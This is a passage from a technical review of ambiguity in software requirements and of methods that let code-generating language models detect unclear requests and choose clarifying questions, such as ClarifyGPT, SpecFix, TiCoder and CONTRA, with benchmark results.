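Missing information may have mattered more. De Bruijn and Dekkers re-examined 13 of the 27 issues that the contractor had accepted as incorrect implementation. They found no written requirement for nine of them, which the contractor had accepted because the testers' complaints seemed reasonable. Together with the five missing requirements and the new feature, at least 15 of the 40 issues concerned something the document never asked for. Some of these gaps were deliberate, since the customer had left many design choices to the contractor,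 but they still led to software that the testers rejected.

The low count for ambiguity also comes from a project in which the contractor knew from the start that the requirements were unclear and held workshops with the customer to clarify them. De Bruijn and Dekkers suggest that a document that looks clear may do more harm, because developers have less reason to question it.

To test whether better wording would help, they also rewrote five ambiguous requirements according to the handbook's rules. The reviewers then agreed on the meaning of four. The average length rose from 25 words to 46, and the work took half a day. The fifth requirement still contained a vague word, and making it precise would have restricted the design more than the customer wanted. Nobody checked whether the new versions matched the customer's intention, and models that rewrite a request without consulting the user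 have the same weakness.

Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues (2013), in *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected*, also reached a sceptical conclusion. Ribeiro and Berry (2020), in *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, describe this study and de Bruijn and Dekkers' as attempts to test whether methods for removing ambiguity are necessary and worth the effort.

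Ribeiro offers an explanation for such results in *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*. Engineers inspect and discuss requirements many times, which seems to resolve much of the ambiguity. But this process may miss ambiguities that people resolve subconsciously, because inspecting a requirement again doesn't help readers who can't see its second meaning.

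This explanation limits what the sceptical results imply for AI systems, because an assistant that receives one message and returns a finished program skips the workshops and repeated discussions. The results support tolerating unclear wording when people have other chances to clarify it, but they don't show that an assistant can safely guess.

Leaving some matters open for a while can also help. Specialists cited by Berry and colleagues argue that early precision can force decisions before anyone has explored the trade-offs. The same applies to users who can't say what they want until they see a rough first version.

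### Disagreement over an ordinary "if"

In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021) found that practitioners disagree widely about the meaning of conditionals, one of the most common forms of requirement. For example, "If the system detects an error, an error message shall be shown" can be read as an implication (E ⇒ M), where an error must produce a message but the message may also appear at other times. It can also be read as an equivalence (E ⇔ M), where the message must appear when there is an error and at no other time.

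Fischbach and colleagues showed 12 conditional sentences to 104 people who work with requirements and asked what happens in each if the condition doesn't occur. In 51% of the 1,248 answers, participants said that the sentence doesn't define this, which corresponds to an implication. In 46.9%, they said that the result doesn't occur, which corresponds to an equivalence. In the other 2.1%, they said that the result occurs anyway, an option the researchers had included to catch careless reading.

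People disagreed even when the subject was familiar. Four sentences described an automatic car door, which the researchers expected everyone to understand. For these, 54.3% of answers favoured the equivalence and 45% the implication. For four sentences about aerospace systems, 53.1% favoured the implication.

Participants also disagreed about timing. Most thought "while" meant the two events happen together, but they were divided over whether "if" and "when" meant the result comes at the same time, immediately afterwards or at some later point. A writer who wants simultaneous events could therefore remove one ambiguity by replacing "if" with "while".

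The likely damage is smaller than the near-even split suggests. A developer who says the sentence doesn't define what happens when there is no error would probably still not show an error message in that case. Participants were asked what they thought the sentence stated, and people who disagree about this may build the same program. The disagreement matters more for testing, because someone who reads the sentence as an implication may never check that the message stays hidden when there is no error. Almost all participants worked in Germany and were not native English speakers, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

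Fischbach and colleagues recommend showing people test cases for when a condition is met and when it isn't, and asking whether the second kind is also valid. For a request such as "If the customer is a student, apply a 10% discount", an assistant could ask whether other customers pay full price. The answer may reveal a discount for pensioners that the user forgot to mention.

### When less detail improves the code

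Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, found that removing detail from a prompt often makes generated code worse, as would be expected if missing detail causes misreadings. But the effect depends on what else the prompt contains. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on 164 short problems from HumanEval and 1,055 longer ones from LiveCodeBench. They made the wording vaguer, removed one constraint, or added formatting noise such as spelling mistakes.

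Removing one constraint lowered the average success rate on HumanEval by 11.8 percentage points, but on LiveCodeBench by only 0.9 points. LiveCodeBench problems state much of their information more than once, in descriptions, constraints and worked examples. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of a list of "distinct positive" integers that meets a certain condition. Without those two words, the list could include negative numbers and the sum could be made arbitrarily low. But the prompt includes sample answers of 18 and 3, which rule this out.

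Many individual results on LiveCodeBench also changed, even though the average change was small. The table shows how many failed solutions became correct after the edit and how many correct ones became wrong, as averages per model.

| Change to the prompt | HumanEval, fixed | HumanEval, broken | LiveCodeBench, fixed | LiveCodeBench, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording | 7.9 | 19.5 | 41.1 | 43.0 |
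| One constraint removed | 4.7 | 24.0 | 29.4 | 38.7 |

Akli and colleagues attribute many of the improvements to removing misleading cues from the original prompts. In one problem, a traveller has to visit every city in a road network by the shortest route. The original prompt included the limit that no road was longer than 10⁹. With that limit, the model subtracted the longest road's length from twice the total length of all roads, and got 14 on an example whose answer is 11. Without it, the model correctly subtracted the length of the longest path through the network. The limit was true and harmless to a human reader, but it may have led the model towards a different problem.

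It is unclear how many of these improvements are luck. Akli and colleagues examined 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded after they removed a constraint, and attributed four to sampling variance. Of 52 cases in which the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B succeeded after vaguer wording, they called three random or unclear. They reached these figures by reading the prompts and programs and judging what had changed. They ran each model once per prompt, with randomness switched off, so they didn't measure how easily an irrelevant edit could change the result.

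Their own data suggest that it could do so often. The paper reports 1,001 fixes on LiveCodeBench, of which vaguer wording produced 411 and removing constraints produced 294. If formatting noise accounts for the other 296, it fixed about as many failures as removing constraints did, without changing what any prompt meant.

Akli and colleagues treat agreement between models as evidence of a real cause. They list 69 tasks that at least two models solved only after the wording was made vaguer, and 27 that at least two solved only after a constraint was removed. But if each model's fixes had fallen at random among the 1,055 tasks, the expected numbers would be about 58 and 31. The evidence is stronger for the 15 tasks that vaguer wording fixed in three or more models, since only about six would be expected by chance. Even so, if a task is at the limit of several models' ability, any edit could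 change the result for all of them.

The study therefore gives builders little reason to remove details that a user has supplied. When a clear request fails, they have better reason to reword it without changing its meaning, which is a form of resampling and keeps the user's requirements intact. To test whether a particular detail misleads a model, an evaluator could run the original prompt, a version without that detail, and several equivalent rewordings many times each. Removing the detail has an effect of its own only if the shortened prompt outperforms the rewordings.

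### Choosing a first remedy

According to Berry and colleagues, perhaps the most effective ways to find ambiguity in a document are to compare how different people interpret it and to tell its author how a reader understood it. Both take more effort than the alternatives, so they suit cases where a misreading would have serious consequences. A simpler remedy is often enough when the surrounding material makes the meaning clear or when any reasonable choice will do.

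The table below matches each type of gap with a remedy to try first. The pairings are based on the evidence and examples above, but none of these studies tests them.

| Type of gap | First remedy | How to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless ambiguity or generality | Infer from context | Take the reading that nearly everyone would choose, or any option that meets the request |
| Clear request, faulty attempt | Resample | Try again, with an equivalent rewording if the same fault returns |
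| Lexical or pragmatic ambiguity | Infer from context | Check earlier messages and files, and ask if two meanings still fit |
| Syntactic or semantic ambiguity | Show an example | Pick a case on which the readings differ, such as a friendly aircraft near restricted airspace |
| Vagueness | Ask | Propose a measurable limit, such as a response within two seconds |
| Incompleteness | Infer from context | Look for the missing fact in available records, and ask if it isn't there |
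| Contradiction | Ask | Name the two conflicting rules and ask which takes priority |
| Tacit knowledge | Show an example | Describe what the program will do in a realistic situation and let the user correct it |

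## Using disagreement between samples as a warning

Several systems treat disagreement between samples as a sign that a request is ambiguous, though drawing more samples can't show which meaning the user intended.

### How the detector works

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, describe the version that later work builds on. It has five steps:

1. A language model writes some test inputs for the request, and simple edits turn them into many more. An edit might add 1 to a number, repeat an item in a list or cut part of a string.
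2. The model writes several programs for the request, with enough randomness that they can differ.
3. The system runs every program on every input and groups the programs whose outputs are all the same.
4. If there is only one group, the system treats the request as clear and delivers one of the programs. If there are more, it treats the request as ambiguous.
5. For an ambiguous request, the model compares one program from each group and writes questions about the differences. The system adds the answers to the request, and the model writes a final program.

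For the request to remove duplicates, the input [1,2,3,2,4] would split the programs into two groups, and the model could ask which result the user wants. If no test input contained a repeated number, all the programs would fall into one group and the model would not ask. The method doesn't require the correct output, so it also works outside a benchmark.

With GPT-4, the detector flagged 140 of 427 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, and the system asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Mu and colleagues recruited ten people to answer, three for each problem. With their answers, GPT-4 solved 80.8% of all 427 problems, up from 71.0%. When a language model answered instead, GPT-4 solved 78.7%. Both the people and the answering model could see each problem's tests, so they knew more about the required output than many users would.

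### False alarms

Mu and colleagues assume that programs behave differently because the model interpreted the request in different ways. But bugs can also make programs behave differently. If one program in ten has a bug, it forms a second group, and the user gets a question about a request that was already clear.

In the data from *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, 14.1% of pairs of GPT-4 programs gave different test results on clear tasks based on HumanEval, compared with 28.3% on ambiguous versions of the same tasks. If one request in five is ambiguous and a detector warns whenever two programs give different results, then at these rates two thirds of its warnings would be about clear requests.

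Drawing more programs catches more ambiguity but also more bugs. The experiment used five programs per task, which makes ten pairs. If one program disagrees with the other four, four of those pairs conflict. On the clear tasks, an average of 14.1% of pairs conflicted, so between 14% and 35% of those tasks had at least one conflict.

When the model is weak, disagreement can fail to distinguish ambiguous tasks from clear ones. CodeLlama solved only 6% of the clear tasks in a set based on another benchmark, BigCodeBench. Its programs conflicted in 50.1% of pairs on the clear tasks and 47.6% on the ambiguous ones, probably because bugs caused most of the differences.

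The number of warnings also depends on the model. In *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) applied an adapted version of ClarifyGPT to 378 requests from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. The adapted ClarifyGPT changed 13% of the requests when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the programs and 30% of the same requests when GPT-4o did, so a warning partly reflects how much the model's output varies.

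The test inputs can also cause false alarms, because the edits preserve an input's type but may break other rules it must follow. If a request concerns strings with balanced brackets, removing one bracket produces an input the user would never supply. Two correct programs may handle that input differently, and the detector would count the difference as ambiguity.

Asking a model directly whether a request is ambiguous hasn't been reliable either. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Claude 3.5 flagged at least 97% of the requests that contained an ambiguous word, but it also flagged nearly all the clear ones, so only about half of the requests it flagged were ambiguous. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a mix of clear and unclear programming tasks to classify. The best score was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All these models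 date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Rewriting the request without asking anyone

Jia and colleagues use disagreement to rewrite the request instead of asking about it. Their system, SpecFix, draws 20 programs, groups them by behaviour and measures how scattered they are by their *semantic entropy*,

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where p_c is the share of programs in group c. The entropy is zero when all the programs behave alike. SpecFix also extracts any worked examples from the request and measures how well the programs satisfy them.

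If at least one group satisfies every example, SpecFix selects the largest such group. Otherwise it takes a program from the largest group and has the model repair it to fit the examples. The model then makes a small edit to the request, so that the wording allows the selected behaviour and rules out the rejected behaviours. SpecFix draws new programs from the edited request to check the change, and repeats the process up to three times.

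One request included the instruction "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". In response, 10% of DeepSeek-V3's programs swapped the case of every letter and then replaced the vowels. The other 90% swapped the case of consonants only, and a majority vote would have chosen one of those. A worked example in the request supported the 10%, so SpecFix selected that group and added the word "Additionally" to the request to show that the operations were separate. Every program generated from the revised request was correct.

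Another request was for a program to delete "repeating" connections from a network. All 20 programs kept the first copy of each connection, although the example in the request showed that no copy should remain. ClarifyGPT's detector would have found only one group, so it would not have asked a question. SpecFix detected the conflict with the example and added, "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input."

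Across three models and two benchmarks, SpecFix changed 24% of the requests. The success rate on those requests rose by about a third on average, which raised the overall success rate by 4.3 percentage points. Most of this gain seems to come from the examples. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, using the examples alone improved the success rate by 4.2%, while reducing entropy alone improved it by 0.9%.

This is what we would expect from the information argument, since nearly every request in these benchmarks contains an example. Without an example, SpecFix can only write the model's most common reading into the request, which has the same weakness as a majority vote. Once the new wording makes all the programs agree, there is also no disagreement left to serve as a warning, so a user who meant something else gets the wrong program without being asked a question.

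### When every sample is wrong in the same way

Richter and Papadakis (July 2026) use the term *semantic collapse* for cases where all the samples behave alike although the request allows several readings. Collapse is benign if the shared behaviour is what the user wanted and *detrimental* if it isn't. The detector can't tell these cases apart, because it finds a single group in both and treats the request as clear.

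Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on 378 problems from MBPP+, 164 from HumanEval+ and 182 from LiveCodeBench. They drew up to 25 programs per request and compared them on the benchmarks' own test inputs.

The altered MBPP+ requests come from Larbi and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to rewrite each task in three ways and had five researchers check the results. For example, one original task was to find the first duplicate element in an array of integers. In the ambiguous version, the task is to find "first repeating items in a group of numbers". The incomplete version omits that the array contains integers, and the contradictory version adds "return last one" to the request for the first duplicate. The tests still require the original behaviour.

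Some of these rewrites remove so much that nobody could guess the original. For example, "get the n smallest items from a dataset" became "get items from a dataset". Akli and colleagues' altered HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench requests keep their worked examples.

Altering the requests made the samples more varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5's inconsistency, the chance that two of its programs differ on a random test input, was 2.79 times as high as on the original requests. But with ten samples, all the programs still behaved alike on 50% to 73% of the altered MBPP+ requests, depending on the model and the type of alteration. With 25 samples, the range was 24% to 62%.

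Detrimental collapse occurs even on the original benchmarks. With ten samples, the rate was over 3% on HumanEval+, 10% to 16% on MBPP+ and 18% to 32% on LiveCodeBench. On the altered requests, it rose to between 23% and 55% for MBPP+ but barely changed for LiveCodeBench.

A more capable model may give less warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably the strongest of the three, and its 25 programs all behaved alike on 61.6% of the contradictory requests, compared with about 50% for the other two models. It produced at least one correct program for only 22.0% of these requests, so on at least 39.6%, all 25 programs were wrong in the same way.

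### How much agreement proves

Suppose a model would write a program with some other behaviour with probability ε. The chance that k samples all miss that behaviour is (1 − ε)^k. To keep this chance below δ, a system needs

$$k \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)}$$

samples. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the answer is 299, which Richter and Papadakis round to 300. If ten samples agree, the same formula only rules out other behaviour that the model would produce more than 26% of the time. For 25 samples, the figure is 11%.

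Richter and Papadakis estimate that drawing 300 samples for each MBPP+ problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391, compared with $13 for ten samples each. At 300 samples, that is about a dollar per problem, which could be worth paying for an important task but not for every small function.

Even 300 samples only put an upper limit on the risk of missing something the model might write. If the model never produces the reading the user meant, the samples will all agree on the wrong one. Disagreement is therefore a reason for a builder to look for a question to ask, but agreement is not enough reason to skip one when a misreading would do serious damage.

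Raising the model's temperature setting, which makes its samples more random, is a cheaper way to reduce collapse. When Richter and Papadakis raised GPT-4.1-mini's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, detrimental collapse on the original MBPP+ fell from 15.1% to 10.3% at no extra cost.

### Questions compared with 25 attempts

Richter and Papadakis also tested GPT-4.1-mini in a loop modelled on ClarifyGPT. Whenever its programs behaved differently, it generated a clarifying question, and a simulated user (a language model given the true intent) answered. The loop continued until all the programs behaved alike. The table compares the results with pass@25 on the same altered requests.

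| Tasks | Altered, 1 attempt | Altered, pass@25 | Altered, after questions | Original, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 36.4% | 48.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 32.7% | 44.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP+, contradictory | 11.2% | 20.3% | 13.8% | 75.8% |
| HumanEval+ | 71.4% | 80.5% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% | 36.8% | 26.4% | 28.1% |

This comparison is biased in both directions. Pass@25 again assumes a perfect selector, which favours resampling. The questions came from differences between the model's own samples, so the results probably understate what better questions could achieve. But the simulated user always knew the answer, which favours asking. Asking also doesn't necessarily use less computation than 25 attempts, because the loop generates several programs before each question.

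Even with these limits, asking questions scored higher than a perfect selector on the ambiguous and incomplete versions of MBPP+. The lead on the incomplete version is less certain because the paper reports identical pass@k figures for GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on that version, and one set may be a copying error.

On LiveCodeBench, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25 attempts add more points (11.6) than restoring all the missing information would (2.9).

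On the contradictory requests, restoring the original wording would add almost 65 points, but neither method recovers much of this. Resampling does better only with a perfect selector. A real system would have to pick the correct program out of 25 without any indication in the request of which half of the contradiction to ignore.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the detector led to a question and how much the questions helped. It assumes that the conversations began with the same samples Richter and Papadakis used to measure collapse. The last two columns cover only the tasks that led to a question.

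| Tasks | Wrong program, no question | Question asked | Success on 1 attempt | Success after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 23.0% | 50% | 18% | 48% |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 32.3% | 44% | 20% | 63% |
| MBPP+, contradictory | 49.7% | 43% | 9% | 15% |
| HumanEval+ | 11.0% | 24% | 26% | 74% |
| LiveCodeBench | 31.9% | 47% | 8% | 11% |

When the detector led to a question on HumanEval+ or the ambiguous and incomplete versions of MBPP+, the success rate roughly tripled. The main weakness on these tasks is that the system often didn't ask a question. On the incomplete version, it asked nothing in about two thirds of the final failures. For the contradictory requests, it delivered a wrong program without asking a question on half of all tasks.

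Detrimental collapse also became more common during the conversations. On the ambiguous version of MBPP+, it rose from 23.0% of tasks to 37.3% after one question. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) cites this rise as evidence that such questions can miss the point that matters. But the success rate also rose after that question, from 36.4% to 46.8%. Each answer makes the sampled programs more alike, so they converge on the right program for some tasks and a wrong one for others. By the end, every remaining failure was a case of detrimental collapse, so the samples would give the user no warning of it.

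### Why these questions can miss the misreading

About half of the ambiguous MBPP+ requests that led to a question still ended with a wrong program, although the simulated user knew the true intent. Richter and Papadakis attribute part of this to how the system chooses its questions. If two wrong programs differ only in how they handle an unusual input, the system asks about that input rather than the mistake they share.

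Suppose a user wants to remove every copy of any number that repeats in a list, but all ten sampled programs keep one copy of each. Nine return an empty list when the input is empty, and one raises an error. The detector finds two groups, so the system asks what to do with an empty list. The user answers, the next ten programs all agree, and the system delivers a program that still keeps one copy of each number. The user may even trust the program more after answering a sensible question.

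Questions can also have nothing to do with how the programs differ. When Jia and colleagues applied their adaptation of ClarifyGPT to the request about swapping cases and replacing vowels, it produced five questions, four of which were irrelevant to the programs' behavior. The fifth addressed the right issue, but the model that answered it using the request's example gave an inconclusive reply. The success rate fell from 10% to zero. A real user might have answered the fifth question correctly, but would still have had to read the other four.

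Both problems arise because the system relies on samples differing by chance. Mitsui instead first identifies a decision the request leaves open, then has a model write two programs that differ on it.

### Medical-device requirements, where samples did disagree

Samples may reveal more when the model writes something other than a program. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into formal logic five times. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, then looked for a state of the machine that satisfied one translation of a requirement but violated another, and found one for 12 of the 64 requirements.

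In one case, one requirement set a limit for detecting air at flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min", and another set a limit for "200 to 400 mL/min". The text doesn't say which limit applies at exactly 200, and the translations disagreed at that value. Testing only at 100 and 300 mL/min would have missed the disagreement. The solver checks every possible value, so it finds a difference even at a single point.

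The solver also finds concrete cases that can be turned into questions, such as which limit applies at 200 mL/min. Hall and Eiers instead had the model use these cases to rewrite the requirements, and left the user to review the result. All 12 then produced matching translations. As with SpecFix, this agreement doesn't show that the new wording matches what the original engineers meant.

Some of the original disagreement may also have come from translation errors. The reported averages imply that the 12 requirements each produced about four different translations in five attempts, which is a lot if the only ambiguity was an unclear endpoint. Nobody independently checked the other 52 requirements for ambiguity, so it is unknown how many had a second reading that all five translations missed.

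## Finding a question whose answer changes the result

A system warned that a request is ambiguous still has to work out what to ask. ClarifyGPT's failures show that even a sensible question can fail to address what the model misread. Four procedures choose the question more carefully. They all generate extra programs or other solutions, as resampling does, but use them to find or test a question.

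### Splitting the possible solutions evenly

Kobalczyk and colleagues call their procedure *active task disambiguation*. It scores questions by *expected information gain*, which is how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. Each round has six steps:

1. The model generates N possible solutions to the request.
2. It writes M candidate questions.
3. For every question and every solution, the system works out how a user who wanted that solution would answer.
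4. It groups the solutions by answer and computes each question's expected information gain, minus the cost of asking.
5. It asks the user the question with the highest score.
6. It adds the answer to the request and begins the next round with solutions that fit the answer.

Suppose the system treats all N solutions as equally likely, so its uncertainty is log₂ N bits. If n_k solutions share answer k, the user gives that answer with probability n_k/N, which leaves log₂ n_k bits. The expected information gain is therefore

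$$\text{EIG}(q) = \log_2 N - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\log_2 n_k = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\log_2\frac{n_k}{N}.$$

For example, a model might write eight programs in response to a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Four keep one copy of each number, and four delete every number that repeats. A question about repeated numbers halves the pool whatever the user answers, so it gains 1 bit. If only one of the eight programs raises an error on an empty list, a question about empty lists splits the pool 7 to 1. The answer has a one in eight chance of leaving a single program, which gains 3 bits, and otherwise gains 0.19 bits, so the average gain is about 0.54 bits.

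The score depends on which solutions the model generates. If all eight programs keep one copy, the question about repeated numbers scores zero, so semantic collapse can cause errors in this method as well as in ClarifyGPT. Kobalczyk and colleagues reduce the risk by instructing the model to generate varied solutions and weighting them equally.

They tested the equal weights in a version of 20 Questions, in which a model had ten yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. The score, from 0 to 10, measured how high the right animal ranked in the model's final list of guesses. GPT-3.5 averaged 6.2 with equal weights but 4.1 when it weighted animals by its own probabilities. Those probabilities often favoured animals the other player didn't have in mind.

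The same game shows how much calculating information gain adds to a model's own judgement. GPT-3.5 scored 4.9 when it wrote one question per round, 5.1 when it wrote five and picked one itself, and 6.2 when the system picked by information gain. The corresponding scores for GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, were 5.5, 6.6 and 6.8. It chose among five questions almost as well as the calculation did, but scored much lower when it wrote only one.

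Kobalczyk and colleagues also tested the method on programming problems that the models often failed. The system asked four yes-or-no questions about what the program should return and got answers taken from the correct solution. The table shows the share of programs that then passed the hidden tests, with and without using information gain to choose the questions.

| Model | HumanEval, unselected questions | HumanEval, selected questions | APPS, unselected questions | APPS, selected questions |
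|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 70.8% | 85.6% | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.6% | 81.5% | 62.9% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.8% | 87.5% | 60.1% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.0% | 65.8% | 18.5% | 26.9% |

Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that selection helps stronger models less. The HumanEval results support this, since the gain falls from 14.8 points for GPT-3.5 to 1.9 for GPT-4o-mini. But on APPS, a set of harder problems, the gain rises from 8.9 points to 12.4. These 2025 results come from models that are now well out of date, so they are weak evidence of how much selection would help a current model.

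A question can improve the result even when the request was clear. Each answer becomes a test, and the system discards later programs that fail it, including those with execution errors. Some of the improvement therefore comes from removing broken programs rather than from recovering intent.

The method takes more computation than asking the first question the model generates. With 20 solutions and five questions, as in the animal game, the paper's formula gives about 125 model calls per round, because the model has to answer every question about every solution. Programming tasks need only about one call per solution and one per question, because running the programs supplies the answers.

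Some questions have uncertain answers even when the desired solution is known. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use a fuller form of the score that allows for this:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(a) - \mathbb{E}_h\left[H(a \mid h)\right].$$

H(a) is the uncertainty about the answer, and the second term is the average uncertainty that would remain if the solution h were known. In an illustrative game about famous people, "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because the answer is hard to predict and would be almost as hard to predict if the system knew who the person was. For the duplicates request, asking whether the user's lists are usually long has the same problem, since the answer may be a surprise but doesn't help to choose between the two readings.

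Choudhury and colleagues also found that models, including GPT-4o, often proposed solutions that contradicted earlier answers, so their system checks each solution and removes any that conflict. The full method raised the success rate in 20 Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply telling the model to ask good questions. But in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026), Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues tested the method in four settings with two smaller models, and in one setting it did substantially worse than ordinary prompting.

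### Showing the user a test

A question in words can be ambiguous. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) introduced TiCoder, which shows the user a concrete test instead. The idea comes from programming by example, in which a user gives sample inputs and outputs and a system searches for a program that fits them. Users often find it hard to think of enough examples, so some of these systems find an input for which the programs that fit so far give different outputs, and ask the user about that input.

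TiCoder has a language model write a pool of programs and a pool of tests, then runs every test on every program. It shows the user the test that splits the programs most evenly. If the user accepts the test, TiCoder removes the programs that fail it. If the user rejects the test, TiCoder removes the programs that pass it. The user can also say that the behaviour is undefined, in which case TiCoder keeps all the programs. After a set number of questions, TiCoder ranks the remaining programs by how many of the generated tests they pass and returns them with the tests the user approved.

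In Lahiri's example, a user asks for a program that finds the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder asks whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. The user says no, so TiCoder discards every program that keeps the repeated 2.

If G⁺ is the set of programs that pass test t and G⁻ is the set that fail it, the test's score is

$$s(t) = \frac{\min(|G^+|, |G^-|)}{\max(|G^+|, |G^-|)}.$$

With eight programs, a 4 to 4 split scores 1 and a 7 to 1 split scores 1/7. When no program crashes, this score ranks tests in the same order as expected information gain.

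The score ignores programs that crash, so it can be misleading. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a request for a program that measures the share of zeros in a list. The top-ranked test used an empty list. Of 80 different programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, so the score was 8/11, or 0.73. The correct program also crashed, because it divided by the length of the list, which was zero. The simulated user therefore answered "undefined", and the question ruled out none of the programs.

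When resampling produces a correct program but can't identify it, a TiCoder question can often help select it. On the MBPP benchmark, GPT-4-32k solved 67.1% of problems with one attempt, and at least one of 100 attempts was correct on 87.4% (pass@100). After one accept-or-reject question to a simulated user, the top-ranked program was correct on 81.6% of problems. Five questions raised this to 83.7%.

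How the system uses the answer also matters. Fakhoury and colleagues added one of the benchmark's own tests to the prompt and had the same model write a single program. The model solved 78.3% of the MBPP problems this way, and 80.9% with all the tests in the prompt. A model can ignore or misapply a test in its prompt, but running the test reliably removes any program that fails it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because TiCoder had 100 programs to choose from.

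Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. Each did three tasks, using a different version of the assistant for each. For each task, they read a description of what a function should do, then looked for the one correct program among five AI suggestions. The first version showed all five. The second had participants accept or reject two tests and removed the suggestions that conflicted with their answers. The third gave the inputs from those two tests and had participants supply the outputs.

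| Measure | No tests | Accept or reject tests | Supply outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgement | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental effort, out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% wasn't. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the effort participants reported, but the differences in time could be due to chance.

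Part of the benefit came from having fewer programs to read. The researchers chose tests that removed one or two of the five suggestions, leaving three or four for participants who answered correctly. Picking one at random would be right 25% to 33% of the time, up from 20% with five. That accounts for only a small part of the rise to 84%, so the tests probably also helped people to understand the task and check the code. The study measured how well people recognise a correct program when one is present. It didn't test whether TiCoder could work out what people wanted from their own requests, because the researchers supplied the intent.

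Supplying an output was harder than checking one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw a test with that output accepted it. When participants had to supply the output themselves, half gave 3. Fakhoury and colleagues caution that people might also have accepted a test that wrongly showed 3. In either version, TiCoder treats every answer as certain, so one wrong answer removes all the correct programs.

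### Checking whether the answer changes the program

TiCoder and active task disambiguation both rank questions by differences among the samples they have. *CONTRA*, from October 2026, starts with the questions and then generates programs to test each one:

1. The model lists possible questions over several rounds and removes duplicates. For each question it writes two plausible answers.
2. It drops questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour.
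3. It drops questions that the request already answers. To do this, it must cite the words in the request that support one answer and rule out the other.
4. For each remaining question, it writes three programs under the first answer and three under the second. The system runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
5. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs agree on it. The system keeps the question only if the two answers lead to different stable outputs on at least one input.
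6. The model picks one of these questions to ask. After each answer it reviews the rest, and it stops when none is still needed or it has asked five.

For the request to remove duplicates from a list of integers, step 2 would drop a question about which data structure to use, and step 3 would drop one about whether the list can contain text. A question about whether to keep one copy of a repeated number or remove every copy would pass step 5, because one set of programs returns [1,2,3,4] for [1,2,3,2,4] and the other returns [1,3,4].

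Writing programs for each answer helps with semantic collapse. Even if the model would always keep one copy of a repeated number by default, the programs written for the second answer have to delete every copy. However, the model still has to think of the question.

Requiring two programs to agree reduces false alarms from bugs. Suppose each program independently has a 10% chance of giving a wrong output on some input. Among six programs for the same request, at least one is wrong 47% of the time, which can trigger a warning from ClarifyGPT. In a given set of three, at least two are wrong only 2.8% of the time, and they can mislead CONTRA only if two of them give the same wrong output.

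The tests used ClarifyCodeBench, the benchmark of programming problems with deleted details, and included 80 complete problems and 419 incomplete ones. *Precision* is the share of questions that matched a deleted detail, and *recall* is the share of deleted details that the questions covered. *F1* combines the two and is high only when both are high. In direct prompting, the model decides whether to ask a question. Ask-or-Assume adds a second agent that reviews this decision. The figures are averages over four models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini.

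| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

CONTRA found about twice as many of the missing details as direct prompting, with slightly better precision. It still missed 62% of them, and more than half of its questions didn't match any missing detail. Some of those questions may have been reasonable, since the benchmark counts only the details its creators deleted.

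Recall is low partly because of the limit of five questions. The questions left after step 5 covered 50.2% of the missing details, but only 21.6% of those questions matched a missing detail. The selection in step 6 raised precision to 45.4% and lowered recall to 38.0%.

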